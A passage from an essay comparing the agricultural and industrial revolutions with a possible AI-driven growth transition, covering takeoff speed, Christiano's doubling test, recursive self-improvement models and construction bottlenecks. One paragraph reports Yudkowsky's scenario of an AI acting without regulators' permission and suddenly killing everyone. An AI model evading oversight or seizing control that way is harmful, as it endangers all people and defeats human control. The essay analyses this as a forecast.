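Mokyr argues that Britain's total output could not have jumped suddenly, because an economy's growth rate is an average across its sectors, just as world growth is an average across countries. If a modern sector makes up 10% of the economy and grows by 4% a year while everything else grows by 1%, total growth starts at 1.3% and reaches only 1.39% after ten years. The two sectors take 74 years to reach equal size.

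Paul Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI in the discussion of Garfinkel's work. He imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. By the time it is a tenth of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and one or two years later it adds about 10. The 5 points correspond to the automated part growing by 50% a year, which doubles it in 1.7 years. After one more doubling, it is nearly a fifth of the economy and adds nearly twice as much to growth.

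In both examples, the new sector starts at a tenth of the economy. It takes 74 years to reach half in Mokyr's example and three to seven years in Christiano's. The amount of warning that total growth gives therefore depends on the doubling time of the new sector, not that of the old economy, which Erdil's rule uses.

The next table extends Christiano's example backwards to when the sector was smaller. It assumes that the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year and that the sector never slows down. The second assumption is generous, given the history of cotton.

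| Sector's share of the economy | Added to growth, doubling every 2 years | Added to growth, doubling every year | Time until it is a tenth of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.004 points | 0.01 points | 11 to 22 years |
| 0.1% | 0.04 points | 0.1 points | 7 to 15 years |
| 1% | 0.4 points | 1 point | 4 to 8 years |
| 10% | 4 points | 10 points | none |

World growth often varies by half a point or more from one year to the next, so the sector's effect would be hard to see until it was around 1% of the economy, leaving four to eight years of warning. Erdil's "less than a decade" is about right in this case, but only because Christiano's sector doubles every year or two. People who tracked the sector itself could have had a decade or two of warning, but with many false alarms.

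A faster-growing sector would give almost no warning. Hanson gave the example of a new phase that doubles the economy every 2.3 weeks and first has a noticeable effect in 2041. It raises the growth rate by 6% that year, for instance from 4.6% to 4.9%, and by less than 0.4% the year before. Within six years of the first noticeable effect, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. The formula for his curve gives a somewhat gentler start, with the effect growing about fourfold a year, but the growth rate would still more than double within two years of the first small rise.

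Christiano's example also treats the automated sector as separate from the rest of the economy. If it depends on slower sectors for power, materials or human work, they will hold it back. Christiano expected some of this, and he doubted that the numbers would imply a very sudden takeoff. If AI instead makes other industries more productive, total growth could rise while the AI sector was still small. The rise in total growth would then give earlier warning, but it would be harder to trace to AI.

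### What to measure for AI

Erdil thought a sector that could start a new phase should be growing fast and plausibly able to keep growing until it dominated the economy. When he wrote, he considered AI research the only serious contender. He still gave AI only a 65% chance of being the cause if a transition happened within about a century, because the cause could be a technology that nobody can see yet, just as nobody could see industry coming in 1400.

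Computing shows how easily such a test can give a false alarm. Hanson noted in 2000 that computing power had doubled every one to two years for decades, the same rate as Christiano's automated sector. Yet the world economy grew no faster over the next two decades than over the previous five. The price of a calculation fell nearly as fast as the number of calculations rose, so the value of computing grew far more slowly than computing power. Counts of AI users, or measures of how much text models produce, could mislead in the same way.

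The table requires the sector's value added, meaning its sales minus what it buys from other firms. Revenue is easier to find but counts some money more than once. When a customer pays an AI company, which pays a cloud provider, which pays a chipmaker, the same dollar can count as revenue at all three firms. Adding up their revenues would overstate the sector's size and place it too close to a tenth of the economy in the table.

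Investment needs different treatment because building a data centre adds to output in the year of construction, whether or not it ever makes money. Only an increase in building adds to growth. If spending on data centres rose from 0.4% to 0.6% of world product in one year, it would add about 0.2 points to that year's growth. If it then stayed at 0.6%, it would add almost nothing the next year. A construction boom can therefore raise total growth for a while before the new sector has produced much, and such a rise is better evidence of investors' expectations than of a change of phase.

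Productivity in the rest of the economy is a better indicator, but a slow one. Mokyr stresses that even fundamental changes in technology typically take a long time to affect national statistics. In Britain, income per person grew more slowly in the first forty years of the Industrial Revolution than in the sixty years before it. Flat productivity early in the spread of AI would be expected whether AI was going to transform the economy or follow the path of cotton exports after 1806. The two cases become easier to tell apart once the AI sector reaches 1% or 2% of world product. If it is still doubling every year or two at that size, then within a few years it will either slow sharply or change the growth rate of the whole economy.

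## What the pattern implies for a future transition

If a new sector did raise the growth rate of the whole economy, the two earlier transitions suggest that the change would take years, not generations. The argument has four premises:

1. Each past transition took less time than the economy had needed to double in the phase before it.
2. Another transition is possible.
3. If one happens, it will resemble the earlier ones in how long it takes relative to the old doubling time.
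4. World product now doubles about every 15 to 20 years.

A third transition would therefore take less than 15 to 20 years, if it happened at all. The argument does not show that one is likely, and someone who expects growth to stay near its present rate for centuries can accept all four premises. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even if growth only continued at the pace of the previous fifty years, the world would be about 34 times richer by 2100.

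Today's doubling time is the best-measured part of the argument. The weakest part is the assumption that a third transition would resemble the first two, since two cases can hardly show how much transitions vary. The past ratios also vary widely, and the table multiplies each one by today's doubling time.

| Past transition ratio | With a 15-year doubling time | With a 20-year doubling time |
|---|---|---|
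| 0.01: farming, on Hanson's curve | 2 months | 2 to 3 months |
| 0.11: farming, if foraging began 200,000 years ago | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.28: industry, ending at a 15-year doubling time | 4 years | 6 years |
| 0.47: industry, on Hanson's curve | 7 years | 9 years |
| 0.96: industry, divided by the doubling time just before it | 14 years | 19 years |

The two-month figure deserves the least weight, because it depends on a foraging phase of two million years. At the slow end of the range, a repeat of the shift to industry could take 19 years. That is still within a working life, but governments would have several election cycles to respond.

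### Hanson's and Bostrom's forecasts

In *Flexible Law Wins*, Hanson applies his strict version of the claim, a quarter of a doubling time, to the present. A quarter of the current 15-year doubling time is a little under four years. He expects the world economy to take about five years to go from its current pace to doubling every few weeks or faster.

He had given a more detailed timeline in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, assuming a transition as gradual as the shift to industry. Within three years of the first clear departure from normal fluctuations, the economy would be doubling every year. Within two more years, it might grow a million-fold. That is 20 doublings, or one every five weeks on average.

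Hanson's own formula produces a million-fold rise in those two years only if the new phase is toward the fast end of his range. With his exponent for industry and a starting doubling time of 15 years, the final doubling time would have to be about ten days. With a final doubling time of a month, the slow end of his range, the economy would grow only about 17-fold in the same two years.

Bostrom used Hanson's figures to calculate that another transition of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks. That calculation starts from the fitted industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, but the world economy has never doubled that quickly. Applying the same speed-up as the shift to industry to a doubling time of 20 years would give a new doubling time of about seven weeks.

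Bostrom wrote that he placed little weight on the pattern of growth phases, and that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously did not need extrapolations from economic history. He mentioned the pattern partly because it is hard to imagine an economy doubling in weeks without minds much faster than human ones. That is a reason to connect the pattern with AI, but not further evidence that the pattern will continue.

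### How the length depends on the size of the speed-up

Multiplying an old ratio by a new doubling time assumes that the next transition would speed up growth about as much as the last two did. For a speed-up of any size, the ratio is 6.34 / (a(k − 1)), where k is the speed-up factor and a is the exponent that sets how sharply the new growth rate takes over.

The next table uses a 20-year doubling time and three exponents: 0.094 (Hanson's value for industry), 1 (the plain sum of an old and a new economy), and 2.4 (Hanson's value for farming).

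| Speed-up | New doubling time | a = 0.094 | a = 1 | a = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150-fold | 7 weeks | 9 years | 10 months | 4 months |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 150 years | 14 years | 6 years |
| 7.6-fold | 2.6 years | 205 years | 19 years | 8 years |

A 7.6-fold speed-up would bring growth to 30% a year, the threshold above which Tom Davidson calls growth explosive in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). By the simple calculation, that change would take 19 years, or 0.96 of a doubling time. With the industrial exponent, it would take two centuries. Any reason to doubt a hundredfold rise in the growth rate is therefore also a reason to doubt that the change would take only a few years.

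The industrial exponent probably makes the smaller speed-ups look too slow, because it comes from a curve that places half of the transition after 2020. The ratio of 0.28, which does not depend on future data, corresponds to an exponent of about 0.38. That exponent gives just over two years for a 150-fold speed-up and 37 years for a tenfold one.

The table's starting point, when growth is a tenth of the way to its new rate, is also late for a very large speed-up. With a 150-fold speed-up, the economy is by then doubling every 15 months, and people would have noticed the change long before. If we measure instead from when growth reaches twice its present rate, the three lengths in the top row become 15 years, 17 months and 7 months.

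### Sudden growth and sudden progress in AI

A rapid change in economic growth does not require a sudden jump in what AI can do. Hanson explains this by picturing tasks as points on a landscape, where a point's height shows how much better people are at that task than machines. As machines improve, a sea rises and covers more tasks. If the water reaches a wide, flat plateau, a small further rise floods a large area, so steady improvement in machines would cause a jump in the number of tasks they could do.

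He expects such a plateau if the cheapest smart machines are computer copies of human brains, since their abilities would match people's on most tasks. It is less clear that this applies to AI trained in other ways, which may be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. There would then be fewer plateaus, and machines would take over tasks more gradually.

Hanson gives three reasons why growth would speed up once machine workers became plentiful, none of which requires the machines to become more intelligent than people. First, factories can make machine workers much faster than families and schools can raise human ones, which he thinks could double or quadruple growth by itself. Second, the cost of computing has fallen faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of workers would start falling at that faster rate. Third, a larger computing industry would attract more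 research, which would make computers improve faster.

AI can also improve abruptly while output barely changes. Writers on AI call the change from AI having minor influence to having overwhelming influence a takeoff, and they measure it in different ways. In AI Impacts' summary of Bostrom's definitions, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Davidson's 2023 framework for Open Philanthropy measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. That definition counts what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Neither length is directly comparable with the length of a transition in world product.

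Yudkowsky expects AI to become dangerously capable without first speeding up economic growth. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he said his main expectation was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". One reason he gave is that regulators and slow-moving institutions would limit AI's effect on output until someone built a system that could act without their permission. For example, a lab might use AI to design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but design time is no longer what delays vaccines.

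Yudkowsky also argued that an AI can have nearly all the components of a later one and still have much less effect on the world. Chimpanzee brains share most of their design with human brains, but chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of humanity's impact. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for impact on the world, whereas AI companies aim for useful products at every stage. Yudkowsky answered that the example still shows what is possible, because a small change in design produced abilities that spread across many domains.

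The agricultural and industrial revolutions cannot settle this disagreement. In both, the new economy grew through the ordinary work and trade of large numbers of people, which is why it appears in population and output figures. If Yudkowsky is right, world product would show no sign of a change until it was too late to matter, and there would be no new growth phase to time. His scenario needs a separate argument about AI, and the pattern in economic history provides little evidence for or against it.

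Output could also be a late indicator in less extreme cases. A comment in the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* imagines the early stages of the shift to industry repeating, scaled to present doubling times. In this scenario, American output doubles in 15 years, then again in 7, and a cautious observer would suspect a new growth phase only at the end of the second doubling. The comment replies to someone who had argued that growth first seemed to accelerate sharply in 1700, and that the point of no return had already passed by then.

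### Christiano's test

Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that uses only world output. He calls a takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Even in a slow takeoff, output would grow by an average of 19% a year during the four-year doubling, about five times as fast as the world economy grows now.

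The word "complete" is essential because the test is only meaningful if the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling starts. If it only had to finish by the time the one-year doubling finished, any economy that never shrinks would pass, because output that has doubled in the last year has also at least doubled over the last four.

Christiano's standard for a slow takeoff can be applied to the past by scaling its two intervals. Four years is a fifth of today's 20-year doubling time, and one year is a twentieth. For the farming economy, which doubled every 909 years, the equivalents are about 180 years and 45 years. On De Long's figures, the first doubling of world product within 180 years was complete by about 1770, and the first within 45 years ran from about 1810 to 1855. The slower doubling ended some forty years before the faster one began, so the shift to industry was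 a slow takeoff by this standard.

For the shift to farming, the equivalent intervals are about 45,000 years and 11,000 years. On Hanson's fitted curve, the longer doubling finished around 4300 BC, while the shorter one started before 15,000 BC and finished around 4100 BC. Nearly all of the shorter doubling falls within the longer one, so the shift to farming was a fast takeoff. If the foraging economy doubled every 22,000 years, the intervals shrink to 4,400 and 1,100 years, and the two doublings overlap by only about two centuries. The shift is still a fast takeoff in that case, but a modest error in the population figures could reverse the result.

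The two historical cases therefore give different results, although both have a transition ratio below 1. Hanson's formula gives the same difference for a future transition. With a 20-year doubling time and a 150-fold speed-up, the industrial exponent produces a full four-year doubling about a year before the first one-year doubling begins, but the plain sum and the farming exponent don't produce one before then. With only a tenfold speed-up, world product would never double in a year, so the test could never be completed.

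The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* gives a simple example in which one part of the economy is driven by AI and the other by everything else. If the AI part grows fast enough, it hardly affects the total until just before it dominates. AI could therefore develop gradually and still fail Christiano's test.

A reply to the post gives an example in which the economy just passes the test. Suppose that AI can do everything people do and that its output triples every year. When AI output equals human output, the total is twice human output. A year later it is four times human output, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before AI catches up, its output is only 1/81 of human output, so the total almost doubles over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference.

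Tripling every year is the same as doubling every seven and a half months, which is about thirty times faster than today's 20-year doubling time. Christiano's own example of an automated sector that doubles every one to two years would easily pass the test. When the two parts simply add up, a speed-up of more than about thirtyfold fails, so Hanson's factors of 60 to 250 all fail. His forecast is a slow takeoff only if the new economy takes hold as gradually as industry did.

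### Models in which AI speeds up growth

Economic theory gives a reason to expect another transition, regardless of how many came before. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy starts from the loop Kremer described, in which output, population and ideas raise one another. The loop broke around 1880, when people began having fewer children as output rose. AI that could replace people in production and research would restore it, because extra output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

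Davidson uses Roodman's data to date when economic growth first passed 0.03% a year (about 5000 BC), 0.3% (1400) and 3% (shortly after 1900). The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took 2.8 times the economy's doubling time when the rise began, and the second took 2.2 times. A third at the same relative pace would have taken 50 to 65 years, bringing growth to 30% a year by about 1970, but it has stayed far below that. A plausible explanation is that the feedback loop through population growth is missing. If so, the acceleration will not resume unless something replaces population growth.

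Davidson considered many objections, including that 30% growth is far above anything yet observed and that tasks nobody can automate would hold the economy back. He cited a survey in which every economist thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the survey did not mention AI or long-run acceleration, and it had no questions about unlikely outcomes. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. He also found stagnation highly plausible, because each new idea takes more research than the last and population growth is slowing.

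Newer models describe AI development itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when better AI would speed up AI research enough for the research to keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers or computing power, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration. An algorithm is more efficient when it needs less computing power to reach the same level of ability. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers improve the algorithms again.

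The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so the value is 1.
- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5. They measure it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one scale.
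- The response of research effort to capability has hardly any direct evidence.

Given the first two values, the third must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. They spread this over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which gave a productivity gain of about 9% per point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make researchers about twelve times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes a different model from the two they compared. The estimate therefore has a wide margin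 of error, but if the survey figure is too high, the true value would be even further below the threshold.

They also expect the response to rise as AI takes on more of the work. In a 2026 note for the research organisation METR, two of them write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities.

AI research could accelerate for years without making world product grow noticeably faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to optimise algorithms, from broad ones that raise economic output. The feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities. AI may improve rapidly at making programs run faster, because computers can check the results quickly, while improving slowly at work whose results are harder to measure.

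The acceleration could also be temporary. If training a model involves two steps and AI speeds up only one, then as the time for that step approaches zero, the other step takes up nearly all the remaining time and progress slows again. Some improvements also have a limit. Software that already uses half of a chip's potential can at most double its efficiency.

Most of these models assume that a given percentage increase in researchers always speeds up progress by the same percentage, however many researchers there already are. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) questions this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two teams that do the same research produce only one result, and some experiments have to wait for others to finish. With today's tools, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity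 within ten minutes.

Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which better tools and coordination can raise. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, progress explodes as in the standard models. If it rises more slowly, the explosion is slower. If it rises slowly enough, automating research lifts growth to a higher, steady rate, which would look like another step from one growth phase to the next. He still thinks an explosion is the most likely result, but notes that researchers have barely studied how fast the limit rises.

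### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for explosive growth in machine intelligence is much too weak. In one model he criticises, from Bostrom's book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. His five objections concern the abilities of AI systems and apply only partly to growth in world product. He sets aside economic forecasts as weaker claims that are contentious but deserve serious consideration.

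His first point is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This applies fully to a forecast that the economy will double every few weeks, but less to a forecast of 10% growth a year, which individual countries have managed while catching up with richer ones.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Semiconductor researchers' productivity fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, so they had to increase their effort enormously to keep doubling chip capacity. AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject rather than the researcher.

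This is a good reason to reject the idea that self-improvement must lead to an explosion, but it does not show that one is impossible, because the number of AI researchers could grow faster than the difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues include diminishing returns in the first of their three numbers, and the result depends on that number's size.

Thorstad's other objections concern bottlenecks, physical limits and the relation between computing power and intelligence. For the last, he cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and similar measures. But whether a gain is linear or exponential depends on the scale. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each extra index point multiplies capability by a constant factor, so a linear rise in the index becomes exponential growth in capability. They point out that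 this choice does not affect whether the loop sustains itself. A forecast of world product needs an estimate of how much each gain adds to output, which chess ratings do not provide.

### Bottlenecks, construction and regulation

Software costs very little to copy, which gives it a great advantage over farmers and factory workers. Hanson imagined that the first machine with human abilities might cost billions of dollars to build, while the millionth copy might cost a few thousand or less. A company would need to train only a few machines and could then copy the best. Farming had to spread at the pace of births and migration, and industry had to spread by building mines, railways and mills. If labour were the only thing in short supply, a transition led by AI could be faster than either, even relative to the doubling time.

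Labour is not the only thing in short supply, however, and work that AI cannot do would limit the gain. Thorstad describes the same limit in computing. If nine tenths of a program's running time can be eliminated and the rest cannot change, the program becomes at most ten times faster. If the economy worked the same way, automating nine tenths of it would raise output at most tenfold.

A tenfold rise is 3.3 doublings. Spread over ten years, it would mean growth of about 26% a year, with world product doubling every three years. Growth would fall back once the rise was complete, because the remaining tenth would again determine the growth rate, so even this enormous rise would not be a new growth phase. A forecaster who saw the middle of it could easily mistake it for one, which is another reason to be careful about identifying a transition while it is under way.

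Construction takes time as well. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates one to three years for a very large data centre. xAI completed its Colossus supercomputer in 122 days, but Epoch AI considers a build time of one to two years more typical even at that scale. Meta's Hyperion cluster, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, had an expected lead time of four to five years.

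Such delays are compatible with a large speed-up but hard to reconcile with one as large as Hanson's. During a two-year construction project, an economy that doubled every two years would double once, while one that doubled every seven weeks would double about 15 times, growing more than 30,000-fold. No one could plan a power station or a chip factory around growth that fast. Construction times would have to shrink to weeks, or nearly all the growth would have to come from things that need no construction. Robots might greatly speed up building, but their factories and energy supply would then set the limit.

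Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that almost nobody is estimating how quickly a very capable AI could develop particular technologies, or what resources it would need. So although models of self-improving AI can help estimate when research would accelerate, how long faster research would take to raise world product remains mostly guesswork.

Hanson expected law to matter more than most technologists assume. A change completed in five years would conflict with many existing rules, and some places take that long just to start revising one. He concluded that the new economy would first grow large where governments could change the rules quickly. Regulation would therefore slow the transition less worldwide than it could in any single country, provided at least one suitable country is permissive.

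Physical projects give local communities more control than Hanson's argument implies. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers can move to another state or country, but each move takes time. A year's delay mattered little during the shift to industry, which took more than two centuries, but it would be a fifth of a five-year transition.
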